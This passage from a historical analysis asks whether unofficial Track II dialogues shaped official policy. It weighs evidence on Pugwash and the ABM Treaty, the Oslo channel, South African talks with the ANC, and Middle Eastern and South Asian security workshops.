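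There is better evidence that officials were paying attention. At a 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limiting missile defences and a military official in the same delegation argued against it. Political leaders learned of their disagreement. That December, Soviet government officials attended a meeting of the study group. Evangelista adds that one Soviet participant was a KGB agent who could have reported to the top leadership, although this does not show that he did.

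The case is therefore better documented at step three of the five-step scale, where officials take notice, than at step two, where a participant carries the idea to them. This is possible because officials can learn of an idea by attending the meeting themselves or receiving reports from an agent there.

Defenders of Pugwash point out that Soviet policymaking was secret, so the lack of records does not prove that scientists gave no advice. They are right, but secrecy isn't evidence that scientists did give advice. If files of this kind stay closed whether or not scientists spoke up, finding nothing in the open ones should barely change our estimate of whether they did. The case for direct advice has to rest on other facts, mainly that the scientists had access, cared about the issue, and took other opportunities to argue for limits.

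### Why the Soviet leaders agreed

By the time of the negotiations, the Soviet government was using the American scientists' reasoning to defend limits on missile defence, both in public and in private exchanges with Washington. Kubbig writes that the Americans brought about "a radical change in the Moscow leadership's position", and that Pugwash and the study group made a major contribution to it. Evangelista makes a similar case but spells out the steps. He argues that the conferences were well known, the participants were prestigious and well connected, and leaders came to understand the strategic objection during the years when Soviet scientists were making it.

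The leaders' language is weaker evidence than it appears, because a government that wants a deal has good reason to describe it in terms the other side likes. Soviet officials could have talked about stability to show that they were ready to negotiate, whether or not they believed the theory.

American officials also made this argument to the Soviets before and during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the official negotiations that produced the treaty. American experts had developed the argument, and the American government had adopted it as the basis for its own position. The scientists' advantage was credibility. A Soviet physicist who had argued with the Americans for years could tell his superiors that the case was sincere and technically sound, while an American negotiator saying the same thing would have seemed to be bargaining.

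Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. Brezhnev and Kosygin badly wanted some arms control agreement with the United States. According to the historian David Holloway, Soviet nuclear strategy was also shifting during the 1960s, from striking first in a crisis towards making sure that enough weapons survived to strike back. This shift made limits on defences easier to accept. Pugwash scientists may have encouraged it, but they are unlikely to have been decisive, because much of the pressure for it came from the military.

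The most damaging rival explanation is that Soviet leaders had stopped believing that missile defence would work. Soviet projects had failed, and internal assessors had judged the technology unviable. If the leaders accepted that judgement, they could sign a treaty with Washington limiting defences and give up little more than a weapon they did not expect to have.

Whether the argument that missile defences were dangerous changed Soviet policy depends on how optimistic Moscow still was about the technology around 1970. Evangelista thinks considerable optimism remained, though it was misplaced. If he is right, wanting an agreement would probably not have been enough to make the leaders give up a promising weapon, and they also needed to believe that defences were dangerous. If the technical advisers were all pessimistic, the leaders would have signed even if they had never heard of crisis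 stability. The surviving evidence does not settle which account is correct, and the two seem about equally likely.

If the optimistic and pessimistic cases are equally likely, and the scientists' argument was unnecessary in the pessimistic case, the chance that it was necessary is at most 50 per cent. The chance is lower still because American officials might have convinced the Soviet leaders without help from Soviet scientists. If there was a 50 per cent chance of that in the optimistic case, the chance that Pugwash made the difference falls to 25 per cent. The figure for the officials is only illustrative, but we would have to be very confident that the scientists were important to put the total near 50 per cent.

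The two explanations partly overlap, which may slightly strengthen the case that Pugwash had an influence. In 1964, American scientists told their Soviet counterparts both that defences would stimulate an arms race and that they would not stop a determined attacker. If some of the Soviet advisers' pessimism came from those conversations, the meetings contributed even if the leaders cared only about whether the weapon worked. The contribution is probably small, though, because the advisers would have learned the same lesson from the failed Soviet projects.

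The claim that Pugwash made the treaty more likely is well supported. Soviet leaders already leaned towards a limit, and respected scientists were in a position to give them another reason to accept one. This claim does not require Pugwash to have been necessary or sufficient for the treaty, which also depended on the SALT negotiators and on the private channel between Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, and Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. Calling the treaty a triumph for Track II diplomacy goes well beyond this claim, because it treats an uncertain contribution as if it had decided the result.

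### What the treaty was worth

The ABM Treaty allowed each country to defend two sites, one around its capital and one around a missile base, and in 1974 the two governments cut this to one site each. The treaty remained in force for thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. That is long enough to reach step five, where a policy lasts.

The treaty's direct effect on the arms race was probably small. The Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing fast after 1972, and unrestricted defences probably would not have made it grow much faster. Neither country had plans for a system that could stop a full attack by the other, so the treaty mostly prohibited things that neither was about to build. The limits on offensive weapons that the two governments agreed at the same time may have mattered more, and Pugwash had little influence on those.

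The treaty's larger value was political, because it gave both governments a common account of what made nuclear forces dangerous, which later negotiators could build on. Some historians doubt how far the agreement went, arguing that many American policymakers never accepted parity with the Soviet Union and kept looking for an advantage. Even so, an agreed vocabulary was useful, and the Pugwash scientists could plausibly have supplied part of it. The programme cost so little that, if the treaty lowered the risk of war at all, even a 25 per cent chance that the programme was necessary for the treaty would make it a very good investment.

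Pugwash is famous largely because of the treaty, so studying it means choosing a case that succeeded, and its results are weak evidence of what the average dialogue achieves. Kubbig draws three conditions for success from it: the scientists raised an important subject at the right moment, built lasting networks, and looked for interests that the two sides shared. These conditions are reasonable, but failed dialogues may have met them too.

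### Sceptical historians

The historian John Krige doubts part of the usual story, in which independent Western scientists met Soviet delegates who had to follow the party line. In his contribution to the 2019 review forum, he says the Westerners "obviously were not" independent. One of his examples is Jerome Wiesner, an engineering professor who became President Kennedy's science adviser. Krige argues that it made no difference whether Wiesner came in a personal or an official capacity, because he would naturally present the views under discussion in Washington.

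If Krige is right, some of the credit for changing Soviet minds belongs to American policy circles, and Pugwash was one more way for them to make their case. He still thinks the conferences mattered, because they mixed scientists with senior policymakers who could take ideas back to their own governments. That is closer to Track 1.5 than to a meeting of private citizens. An insider like Wiesner may also have been more useful to a Soviet listener than a lone critic, since the listener could learn what Washington might accept.

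Other historians are mainly cautious. Lodovica Clavarino, reviewing the journal issue that Kraft and colleagues edited, considers Pugwash's effect on nuclear policy the hardest question to assess, and thinks the contributors were perhaps wise not to tackle it fully. She also notes that Joseph Rotblat, one of Pugwash's founders, wrote many of the works about it. Kraft and colleagues call Evangelista's book the only in-depth study to place the Soviet group in international politics, so most later claims about missile defence go back to one scholar. They think Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion and "may have" influenced policy directly.

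Their supporting evidence includes messages from heads of state, praise from Kissinger and Mikhail Gorbachev, and the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, which Pugwash shared with Rotblat. These show that important people respected Pugwash, but the messages don't show that heads of state read its conference papers.

### The 1963 test ban

British Pugwash (2025) also describes the conferences as "widely credited" with laying the foundations for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited all nuclear tests except those underground. *Pugwash literature review* (2019), by the historian Paul Rubinson, examines the scholarship and was written for a project on the history of philanthropy that Open Philanthropy funded. According to Karnofsky, the historians it covers associate Pugwash particularly with the test ban and the ABM Treaty, and in both cases the review cites people closely involved in the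 negotiations who credited the conferences directly.

Negotiators are good witnesses because they know which proposals were discussed and who introduced them. But they are less reliable on what would have happened without Pugwash, and some may have been praising friends. Karnofsky finds the case for influence fairly strong, but notes that he relied on a literature review rather than a detailed case study.

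Governments did not need Pugwash to give them the idea of stopping nuclear tests. The Soviet Union and the United States observed a moratorium on testing from 1958 to 1961, which began only a year after the first Pugwash conference. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) classes the moratorium as cooperation that partly succeeded and then failed. By 1963 both governments had years of experience with the idea but lacked an agreement that would last.

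Two other developments helped to produce the treaty. One was the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Witherspoon, Wichterman and Singh (2024) observe in *Modernizing Sino-U.S. Confidence-Building Measures* that the superpowers did not engage seriously in reducing nuclear risks until the crisis had brought them to the brink of war. The other was public anger about fallout, which the State Department's short history links to the treaty's origins. Krige suggests that historians investigate whether Pugwash's work on fallout affected the treaty's drafting and signing, and he regards the lack of such a study as a missed opportunity.

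Such a study would have trouble separating cause from effect. Pugwash was an important early forum where scientists compared what they knew about radiation, which may have strengthened the public case against testing. But the 1954 accident in the Pacific both alarmed the public and prompted the founding of Pugwash, so the campaign against testing and the conference would tend to grow together even if neither did much to help the other.

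| Link in the route | Missile defence (1972) | Test ban (1963) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign experts persuade a participant | Good evidence: two witnesses date one senior scientist's change of mind to 1964 | Karnofsky's summary names nobody who changed his mind |
| The participant advises leaders | Thin: the scientists had access, but there is almost no record of their advice | Negotiators credit the conferences |
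| Leaders change position because of it | Uncertain: leaders may already have given up on the technology | Doubtful: both governments had already tried a moratorium, and the 1962 crisis gave them a new reason to agree |

The test ban case has better testimony from people near the decision, but the path leading up to the decision is clearer for missile defence. Finding an archival memo from a Soviet scientist to Kosygin about missile defence would make the ABM case much stronger. A similar memo about testing would add less, because the recipient would already have known the idea.

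### Gorbachev's advisers and the Dartmouth Conference

The same route may have worked again in the 1980s. Rubinson's review, as Karnofsky quotes it, reports that Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons. The review names two of Gorbachev's foreign policy advisers, Georgii Arbatov and Yevgeny Velikhov, in this connection. The 1972 case has no such statement from a leader that the advice reached and affected him. But Gorbachev was a politician praising Pugwash to its long-serving head. The historian Lawrence Wittner also believes that the antinuclear movement as a whole, of which Pugwash was only one part, heavily influenced Gorbachev.

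The Dartmouth Conference, a series of unofficial meetings between American and Soviet citizens that began in 1960, ran alongside Pugwash for the rest of the Cold War. Its historian, James Voorhees, distinguishes direct influence on a government's policy from indirect influence on the climate of opinion in which officials make it. Indirect influence may be more common, but it is much harder to test. Evangelista could look for a particular scientist, the date on which he changed his mind, and the officials he knew. A gradual change in what sensible people in Moscow or Washington thought possible cannot be traced to one person or date, and by the time it affects a decision, the officials may believe the idea was always their own.

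## Drafting proposals for negotiators: the Israeli–Palestinian and South African talks

The Pugwash scientists brought home an argument, but participants in other dialogues have brought home a draft, such as a statement of principles, a plan for sharing water, or a list of conditions on which two enemies would agree to meet. Officials find a draft easier to use because they can keep one paragraph and throw away the rest. Researchers find its influence easier to trace because they can compare the unofficial text with the official one. The best-known example is the Oslo channel, the secret talks in Norway that led to the first agreement between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) in September 1993.

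### From two academics to a signed declaration

Israel was already holding official talks with Palestinians in Washington when the Norwegian meetings began. The rules kept the PLO out, so the Palestinian delegates came from the West Bank and Gaza. Waage (2005), in *Norway's Role in the Middle East Peace Talks*, explains that these delegates never became independent of the PLO. They kept raising matters Israel did not want to discuss, such as settlements and the legality of the occupation, and the talks stalled.

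Yossi Beilin, an Israeli Labour politician, and Terje Larsen, the head of a Norwegian research institute, came up with the plan for a second channel. They agreed on it in April 1992, two months before an Israeli election, according to the Israel State Archives' *Introduction* to its Oslo papers, which relies here on Beilin's own book. Labour won, Yitzhak Rabin became prime minister, and Beilin became deputy to the foreign minister, Shimon Peres. Rabin had long competed with Peres for the party leadership and kept him out of the main negotiations, which gave Peres and Beilin good reason to want their own channel.

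In December 1992 Yair Hirschfeld, a history professor and Beilin's partner in a small policy research group, met Ahmed Qurei, the head of the PLO's economics department, usually known as Abu Ala, at a London hotel. The meeting broke Israeli law, and Time's *Swimming the Oslo Channel* reports that earlier private attempts by other Israelis had all failed. On 20 January 1993 Hirschfeld and a fellow academic, Ron Pundak, met Abu Ala and two aides in a small Norwegian town.

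The papers Hirschfeld kept provide dates for the next steps, which appear in the Israel State Archives' *List of Documents*. On 24 January the two academics wrote to Beilin that Abu Ala had proposed an Israeli withdrawal from the Gaza Strip, and that the PLO chairman, Yasser Arafat, had confirmed the message. That letter, sent four days after the first meeting, is step two of the five-step scale. On 18 February Hirschfeld told Beilin that the next step was to inform Rabin. By 21 March the group had a joint draft, named after the town of Sarpsborg. Unlike most organisers of such projects, Hirschfeld had a clear route to a decision maker, since he only had to write to his partner.

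Peres was enthusiastic and Rabin very sceptical. On 25 April Peres gave instructions for the next meeting, so the academics now had a minister's instructions but still no official status. The Palestinians did not know whether Peres and Rabin were aware of the talks, and in early May Abu Ala threatened to end them unless Israel sent an official. By then Norway's new foreign minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, had joined a round, which made it awkward for Israel to keep sending professors. Later in May Israel sent Uri Savir, the director general of its foreign ministry. Waage calls what followed the first formal negotiations between Israel and the PLO. Hirschfeld and Pundak stayed on the team in a minor role.

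In June, Joel Singer, a lawyer who had spent twenty years with the Israeli military, reviewed the academics' draft. He thought it "extremely positive" that it transferred powers gradually over five years, starting at signature. He then wrote a new version, which the Palestinians received in early July.

| Subject | Academics' draft, March 1993 | Singer's draft, July 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaza | Complete Israeli withdrawal, then a temporary Egyptian or UN trusteeship | Palestinian autonomy without a trusteeship; the army leaves, except from the settlements |
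| West Bank | Powers pass to the Palestinians step by step | Partial autonomy in the main towns, starting with Jericho |
| East Jerusalem | Inside the area of Palestinian self-rule | Omitted |
| Unresolved disputes | Binding international arbitration | Omitted |

The Palestinians answered on 10 July with 26 demands, including a road between Gaza and the West Bank outside Israeli control and votes for Palestinian residents of East Jerusalem. The talks nearly collapsed twice that month. Savir then offered mutual recognition if the PLO accepted Israel's latest text. On 18 August Holst joined Peres in Stockholm and settled the last points with Arafat in eight hours of telephone calls. Savir and Abu Ala initialled the declaration in Oslo two days later, during a visit by Peres that was officially about other matters (Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Norway's involvement in the peace process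 in the Middle East*, 1999). Arafat and Rabin exchanged letters of recognition in September, and on the 13th Peres and the PLO's Abu Mazen signed the Declaration of Principles at the White House. The Los Angeles Times (1993) counted 18 secret meetings over eight months.

### When Oslo stopped being unofficial

The Declaration of Principles came out of official negotiations. Both delegations had authority to agree terms from May onwards, so by then Oslo was a Track I back channel.

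The first four months are harder to classify. Carson (2012), in the student research paper *Track Two Diplomacy Transfer in the Middle East Peace Process*, calls Oslo the most notable example of Track 1.5. But officials attend Track 1.5 meetings in a personal capacity, and Abu Ala and his aides were working for Arafat, who controlled the Palestinian side. Waage describes the early meetings as too informal even for a back channel, because they were meant to find ideas that could go back to Washington. The talks may be best described as official for the PLO and unofficial for Israel.

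Israel gained more from this arrangement. When Abu Ala accepted an interim deal that postponed borders and refugees, Israel learned what Arafat would accept. But Hirschfeld was a history professor, so when he accepted binding arbitration, the PLO did not learn whether the Israeli government would. The ground rules let either side withdraw any position, but Israel lost almost nothing by doing so because its government had never taken the position. Singer's draft therefore shocked the Palestinians, who had expected the March text to be the basis for the official talks.

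### How much the academics contributed

Some of the March draft survived into the final agreement, so the unofficial phase contributed to the outcome. The surviving ideas were mostly old, though. The Washington talks already had a mandate to negotiate an interim period of self-government and leave the hardest issues for later. Peres had suggested to Egypt's president in November 1992 that autonomy should start in Gaza, and Egypt had made the same proposal in the 1970s. Negotiators also had other drafts. A United Nations compilation includes an American draft declaration for the Washington talks, dated 30 June 1993.

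Israel learned from the unofficial meetings that the PLO's leaders would accept an interim deal that conceded nothing to them on Jerusalem, refugees or borders. It could not have learned this reliably in Washington, where the PLO had no seat. The academics also showed that the PLO could keep a secret and that Israelis could work with its negotiators. These were large contributions to the process, because the meetings created a negotiation between the two parties that could make a deal.

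Israel and the PLO would probably have made some direct contact within a few years even without the Norwegian channel. Arafat first suggested Norway as a channel in 1979 and tried again in 1989, and Israel showed no interest. The offer was much the same in 1993, but the politics had changed. Arafat had lost money from the Gulf states and much of his standing by appearing to support Saddam Hussein. Rabin had promised voters an agreement with the Palestinians within six to nine months, and the Washington talks were stuck.

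Without the unofficial phase, a deal might have taken longer or never been reached. Waage believes that without the trust and encouragement the Norwegians supplied, the Oslo talks might not have happened and certainly would not have produced an agreement. Her judgement carries some weight because she is a severe critic of Norway's role. The unofficial phase probably brought forward a deal that the PLO's weakness had already made likely, and probably had only a modest effect on its terms.

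The surviving evidence is uneven. Fischer (2022) introduced the first publication from Hirschfeld's collection, which holds about 200 files, of which the archive had declassified 31. The collection does not cover the high-level meetings that Rabin attended, and the state archivists have found no record of the talks in the government's files. Waage, in a later article on the Institute for Palestine Studies site, says she had no original Norwegian documents and worked largely from interviews. Historians therefore know what the academics told Beilin and on which day, but they know much less about why Rabin, the sceptic whose consent mattered most, agreed.

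### Water and Jerusalem

Unofficial groups also worked on subjects that the official negotiators found too difficult or too technical. IPCRI, a joint Israeli–Palestinian research centre, ran two such forums. One brought water scientists together with officials from Israel's science and environment ministries and met nine times. The other drafted a detailed model of Jerusalem at peace as an open, physically undivided city.

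In 2009, Cuhadar compared four initiatives on water and Jerusalem to see what became of work like this. The organisers passed on their results mainly by working with influential people. She found that the initiatives contributed mostly to the negotiation process, and that these contributions followed a pattern in what participants learned and how they used it. She observed transfer to an outcome only once, when the organisers carried out their transfer strategy effectively, the negotiators were open to outside information, and there was political willingness to act.

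The result counts against an assumption that was common when these dialogues began. According to Carson, John Burton, who ran some of the earliest workshops in the 1960s, thought that solutions would simply move into official negotiations, partly because his participants were close to decision makers and partly because the solutions would be obvious. Cuhadar's organisers also had influential participants, but their solutions mostly did not reach official negotiations.

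What participants learn in a dialogue is easier to carry into official policy than a text they draft. A hydrologist who has spent two years with colleagues from the other side understands which of their demands are fixed, and if her government later asks for advice, she can use that knowledge without anyone's permission. A draft text needs an official with the authority to adopt it. On Jerusalem, that official would be a prime minister, who would have to defend the decision in public.

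Organisers also control only one of Cuhadar's three conditions. They can plan the transfer, but they cannot make negotiators listen or leaders want a deal. If each condition held half the time, independently, all three would hold together one time in eight. The last two probably go together, since a government that wants an agreement tends to send negotiators who are looking for ideas. Outcome contributions would then cluster in short periods, and a good plan finished two years too early would not influence the talks unless somebody kept promoting it.

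### Unequal sides

Cuhadar identifies another barrier: people and ideas passed unequally from the initiatives into the negotiations. For example, if two Israeli members of a joint water project join the Israeli delegation while their Palestinian colleagues stay at the university, the Israeli delegation learns how Palestinian experts rank their needs, but the Palestinian delegation learns nothing equivalent. The project's joint proposal also loses most of its value, because the Palestinian negotiators have never seen it and it looks to them like an Israeli paper. The project might well leave the Palestinians, the weaker side, worse off than if their experts had never attended.

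The imbalance was worse at Oslo because it extended to everything outside the room. The Norwegians gave both delegations the same cars, the same hotel rooms and the same time to speak, and Waage thinks this made the Palestinians feel equal to the Israelis when they were not. An experienced lawyer drafted Israel's text. Arafat settled the final wording by telephone, in a language he spoke poorly, without foreign advisers in the room.

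Norwegian officials could also press the PLO by telling it that it would never get a better offer, but they had no way to press Israel. Dennis Ross, an American diplomat, said, "Norway had to embrace the Israeli position. It would be no deal otherwise." Waage finds no evidence that the Norwegians tried to persuade the Israelis of the Palestinian view, or told the Palestinians where Israel might give way.

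This helps explain why so few terms from dialogues make it into treaties. Participants in a well-run dialogue work as equals, so they tend to write the agreement that equals would reach. The stronger government then compares that draft with what it could get by holding out. Singer removed the provisions on arbitration, trusteeship and East Jerusalem, which would have limited Israel's freedom of action, and kept those that suited both sides or just Israel.

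Jan Egeland, Norway's deputy foreign minister, reasonably argued that an imperfect peace was better than a perfect war, and Arafat did gain a territory, an administration and Israel's recognition. Waage herself does not accuse the Norwegians of sympathy for Israel. Once they had accepted that a weak country could host the talks only on terms acceptable to the stronger party, their only alternative was to have no role. A narrower criticism still holds, which is that nobody in the room was responsible for helping the weaker side judge the text.

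### Jerusalem ideas at Camp David

In July 2000 President Clinton brought Arafat and the Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak to Camp David to attempt a final agreement, including on Jerusalem. Çuhadar and Dayton describe how American mediators there tried out an Israeli dialogue organisation's ideas on Jerusalem. An Israeli negotiator who suggests sharing a neighbourhood has made a concession, so it is useful to have an American raise the idea as a question instead. Hirschfeld and Pundak had thought of the same device in January 1993, when they reported that Abu Ala's Gaza plan would at first appear as an "American plan".

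The device cannot correct an imbalance between the sides, though. If the ideas reach the mediators through an Israeli organisation alone, Palestinian negotiators may see them as an Israeli proposal presented by Americans, even if Palestinian experts helped to write them. On the five-step scale, the Jerusalem ideas reached step four with the Americans, if testing an idea on the parties counts as acting on it. They went no further when the summit failed, but it's hard to attribute the failure to the ideas, since the two leaders also disagreed on refugees and territory.

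Two other unofficial texts covered far more than the March 1993 draft but achieved much less. In 1995 teams working for Beilin and Abu Mazen wrote an outline of a final settlement, finishing it days before an Israeli extremist assassinated Rabin. No Israeli government adopted it. In *History of Track Two Peace Negotiations*, Cohen-Almagor interviewed the Palestinian negotiator Hussein Agha about that text, the later Stockholm channel and Camp David. Agha had worked on different assignments for both Arafat and Abu Mazen, so this dialogue had access to Palestinian leaders.

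The other text was the Geneva Initiative of 2003, which Beilin helped lead while out of office. *Ingredients of a Successful Track Two Negotiation* (2016) calls it the first and still the only detailed proposal for an Israeli–Palestinian peace agreement. Despite that detail, neither government was prepared to negotiate on the basis of it. The vague Sarpsborg draft led to a signed agreement because Peres wanted one that spring and Arafat needed one. Funders should probably give good timing priority over a better text.

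### White South Africans and the ANC

In South Africa the main obstacle came earlier, in getting the two sides to negotiate at all. The African National Congress (ANC) was illegal, its leaders were in prison or exile, and the government said it would not negotiate with terrorists. The useful product of a dialogue was therefore a set of conditions for starting negotiations.

The first contact took place in October 1984, when the Cape Town professor Harvey van der Merwe flew to Harare and introduced himself to the ANC, according to South African History Online's *Delegations and dialogue between ANC and internal non-government groups*. More than a hundred delegations followed between early 1985 and the ANC's legalisation in 1990. The government would once have punished such trips but now mostly ignored them, because prosecuting well-known white citizens would have divided white opinion further.

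The organiser of the talks at Mells Park, a country house in England, chose participants with unusual care, and the ANC in effect told him whom it needed to reach. In June 1986 the organiser, Michael Young, an adviser at the mining company Consolidated Gold Fields, asked the ANC's president, Oliver Tambo, what a company like his could do. Tambo asked him to build a bridge to Afrikaners close to the government. Sowetan's *Secret talks that led apartheid state, Struggle stalwarts to table* (2021) reports that Young then recruited the academics Willie Esterhuyse and Sampie Terreblanche, who both appear to have belonged to the Broederbond, a secret society of the Afrikaner elite.

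A larger conference in Dakar in July 1987 brought liberal whites together with the ANC. Du Preez recalls in *Meeting The Agents Of Satan* that the participants unanimously preferred a negotiated settlement and named the attitude of those in power as the main obstacle. That declaration was unlikely to persuade the government, but the conference also had a less visible connection to it. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported, citing unnamed sources, that South Africa's National Intelligence Service had recruited one of the white delegates beforehand.

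According to the same report, the government had twice offered to send senior cabinet members to meet the ANC. The ANC asked through the delegate what the agenda would be, which ministers would come, and whether the government would agree not to keep the discussions secret. He delivered the questions when he got home, but the government had not replied two months later. If the anonymous sources were right, this was a clear case of step two, and the government's offers show that it was already interested. As with the KGB agent in the Pugwash study group, an intelligence service may have been a better route to the leadership than any of the scholars.

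*Evaluating the Contributions of Track-Two Diplomacy to Conflict Termination in South Africa* (Lieberfeld, 2002) is the most direct study of influence. Lieberfeld examined three unofficial initiatives and concluded that meetings between 1985 and 1990 produced "direct, substantive inputs" into official decisions about negotiating. Each side learned from the meetings what the other required before it would enter official talks. The meetings also clarified both sides' goals and gave officials practice in dialogue, and some of those officials came to have a stake in a formal negotiation. White participants in touch with central decision makers came away less afraid of the ANC because a shared South African identity had emerged in the talks.

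Lieberfeld also finds that the meetings had indirect effects. They made it more respectable to advocate negotiation, got each side's supporters used to the idea of talking to the enemy, and encouraged the growth of liberal parties and organisations that favoured a settlement, which made official talks less politically risky. The meetings had these effects even though the ANC and the government each hoped to use them to divide and weaken the other.

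Nearly all of these are process contributions. Lieberfeld claims only that the dialogues gave decision makers a sense that negotiation was possible, which complemented their existing sense that it was necessary. The necessity came from unrest, economic pressure and international isolation, which the dialogues did not create. The government also had its own source of information, because ministers and officials had been meeting Nelson Mandela in prison since the mid-1980s. It would very likely have opened negotiations without the unofficial meetings, but perhaps later and with less idea of what the ANC would accept.

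Three initiatives are also a small sample of more than a hundred delegations, and a scholar studying influence would probably pick well-known ones. The other delegations may have achieved nothing individually, but their number could still have mattered, because the hundredth trip was much less scandalous than the first. Studying any single meeting would not reveal this effect.

The balance of power in South Africa differed from the Israeli–Palestinian one. The government had the army and the police, but the ANC had the support of most of the population and much of the world. Neither could expect to dictate terms by waiting, so the government had more reason to take seriously what visitors learned from the ANC in Lusaka, Dakar and England.

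### After the politics turned

Only part of the Oslo declaration lasted, and Waage traces some of its weakness to the text. The declaration's timetable depended on trust between the parties and on Israel's assessment of Palestinian performance, so Israel could stop carrying it out when trust broke down.

The academics' draft would have let the Palestinians take a dispute over a late withdrawal to binding arbitration. This is unlikely to have saved the process, since Israel would probably not have signed an agreement containing it, and a later government might have ignored an arbitrator's ruling. Still, negotiators had discarded the part of the draft that dealt with what would happen if relations went bad.

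In South Africa, the official talks broke down in 1992 but resumed, leading to the 1994 election and a constitution that has lasted. Official negotiators settled the constitution's terms, so the unofficial meetings deserve little direct credit for it. The meetings contributed to the negotiating process instead, which is in one respect safer than contributing to the outcome. Once the official talks could survive a breakdown without help, that contribution was complete, and later events could not undo it.

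For long periods, Track II dialogues on Jerusalem had no official talks to help. Carson studied two projects, one on governing the Old City and one on an international security presence after a peace agreement. Both included influential participants with close ties to officials, as the literature recommends, but she found their success difficult to assess because no negotiations were under way. Michael Dumper, who worked on the peace process from 1992 to 2023, including through Track II discussions of Jerusalem and refugees, called his farewell lecture "How Did I Get It So Wrong?" (Dumper, *The Middle East Peace Process*).

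Politics has disrupted Israeli–Palestinian cooperation even on water, which both populations need every day. Frings and Lutz's *A Breakthrough at Long Last?* describes how the official Joint Water Committee, which the two governments set up under the Oslo agreements, was inactive for years before they decided to revive it. Three decades after Oslo, USIP's *The Game-Changing Potential of Water in the Israeli-Palestinian Conflict* still called water a driver of conflict.

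A smaller project won official approval while the wider negotiations were stalled. The Palestinian Water Authority and the Israeli military body that administers much of the West Bank had disagreed for years about the route of a pipeline to farmers in the Jordan Valley. A Track II forum offered to help and mediated an agreement after four years, according to the organiser's own account in the Arava Institute's *September 2022 News Brief* (2022). In July 2022 the Israeli body issued a building permit for 30 kilometres of pipe. Neither side had to give up a position on sovereignty and no prime minister had to defend the deal, but the Palestinians still needed Israel's permission to build the pipeline.

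## Regional security workshops in the Middle East and Asia

Organisers of regional security workshops invite officers, officials and scholars from hostile neighbouring states to a series of meetings and teach them the concepts of arms control. Participants usually go home without a new argument for their leaders or a draft for negotiators, but organisers hope they will use what they learned later in their careers. For example, a naval officer who spends a week studying how two navies avoid collisions might later run his navy's planning staff, or join a delegation on which nobody else knows the subject.

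Regional security workshops change their participants much more often than they change policy, and much of the disagreement about them is over how often changes in participants lead to changes in policy.

### Kaye's study of two regions

*Talking to the Enemy* (Kaye, 2007) compares regional security workshops in two cases, the Middle East and South Asia. Kaye did the study for RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its security work for the Defense Department. The workshops brought together people from several countries in one region to discuss arms control and "cooperative security", the idea that rival states can make themselves safer by sharing information and accepting limits instead of trying to outbuild each other.

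Kaye divides the work of a dialogue into three stages, which may overlap or come in a different order. In "socialization", outside experts, often Western, introduce a small group of influential people to security concepts and correct their mistaken beliefs about their neighbours. In "filtering", the ideas spread to a wider public through the media, parliaments, schools and civil groups. In "policy adjustment", governments change a military doctrine, sign an agreement or set up an arms control regime.

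The five-step scale does not measure filtering because it covers only an idea's path from a meeting to an official. Kaye includes the public because a government that adopts a cooperative policy has to defend it at home. In both regions, opponents can accuse a weak government of serving a Western agenda, so officials who privately like an idea may still not pursue it.

Kaye's method can show that ideas from the workshops later appeared in official language, but it is less able to show that they would not have appeared without the workshops. Comparing two regions cannot isolate the cause of any difference between them. There is also a possible conflict of interest, since the American government paid for some of the most prominent Middle Eastern groups and pays for much of RAND's security research. But Kaye's main finding, that workshops rarely produce dramatic changes of policy, is not one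 a sponsor would want.

### What the participants learned

About 100 unofficial security events on the Middle East took place during the 1990s. They had some 750 participants, perhaps 200 of them from armed forces. RAND's summary of the study gives an average of one event a month, though 100 events in ten years is about ten a year. By 2007, thousands of people had attended at least one.

Before the 1990s, few people in either region knew even the basic concepts of arms control. Kaye credits the dialogues with creating large, well-connected groups who understand them. This is her strongest finding, and it is easy to believe because Egyptian and Israeli brigadiers had hardly anywhere else to study inspection methods together.

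However, officials can know a concept without believing in it. Kaye reports that senior Iranian advisers gave talks that closely matched the language of the workshops, and that high-level Egyptian officials referred to workshop ideas in speeches. An Iranian adviser who praises cooperative security may have changed his mind, or he may be using the phrase as a polite way to ask American forces to leave the Gulf. The same doubt arose over Soviet leaders who repeated American arguments about missile defence.

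Some participants resisted the ideas entirely and left as committed to their government's position as when they arrived. Some of them came to think worse of the adversary. Kaye still advises organisers to invite people who start out hostile, because some will later hold important offices.

| Region | Changed people | Changed or considered policy |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East | Iranian advisers and Egyptian officials used workshop language in public | Workshop concepts influenced parts of the Israel–Jordan peace treaty; Gulf and Arab League officials discussed a Gulf zone free of weapons of mass destruction |
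| South Asia | A Pakistani general active in several dialogues became ambassador to Washington; Indian officials turned outsiders' ideas into an initiative of their own | India and Pakistan adopted notice of missile tests and other measures; officials took up a plan for a gas pipeline |

The general was Mahmud Ali Durrani, who had also published a book in favour of cooperation with India. After Washington, he became Pakistan's national security adviser, the sort of post that organisers hope their participants will reach. In January 2009, less than a year after he took the job, the prime minister dismissed him for telling journalists, without permission, that the surviving gunman from the Mumbai attacks was Pakistani.

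A rough calculation shows how so much training can lead to so little policy. Suppose that workshops train 200 officers, that one in twenty reaches a post with real influence, and that half of those still hold the views they formed in the workshops. That leaves five people. These figures are invented, apart from the 200, which is close to RAND's count for the Middle East. If there is a one in four chance that their governments will want an agreement while these five are in office, the workshops will probably change nothing. But if the governments do want one, five well-informed people will already be in office.

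Even then, the workshops could not be credited with the five promotions, because organisers look for promising officers, who get promoted anyway. The workshops can be credited only with any change they made in what those officers think and know.

### The official talks and why they stalled

For a few years the Middle East also had official talks on the same subjects. After the Madrid peace conference of October 1991, governments set up five regional working groups to meet alongside the direct negotiations between Israel and its neighbours. The United States and Russia chaired one of them, Arms Control and Regional Security (ACRS). Israel, a Palestinian delegation and about a dozen Arab states took part. Syria and Lebanon refused to attend, and the organisers did not invite Iran or Iraq.

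In the "operational" meetings, the delegates drafted practical measures, including rules to prevent incidents at sea, cooperation on search and rescue, advance notice of military exercises, a communications network, and a regional security centre in Jordan. In the "conceptual" meetings, they discussed the long-term goals of arms control in the region and tried to agree on a declaration of principles.

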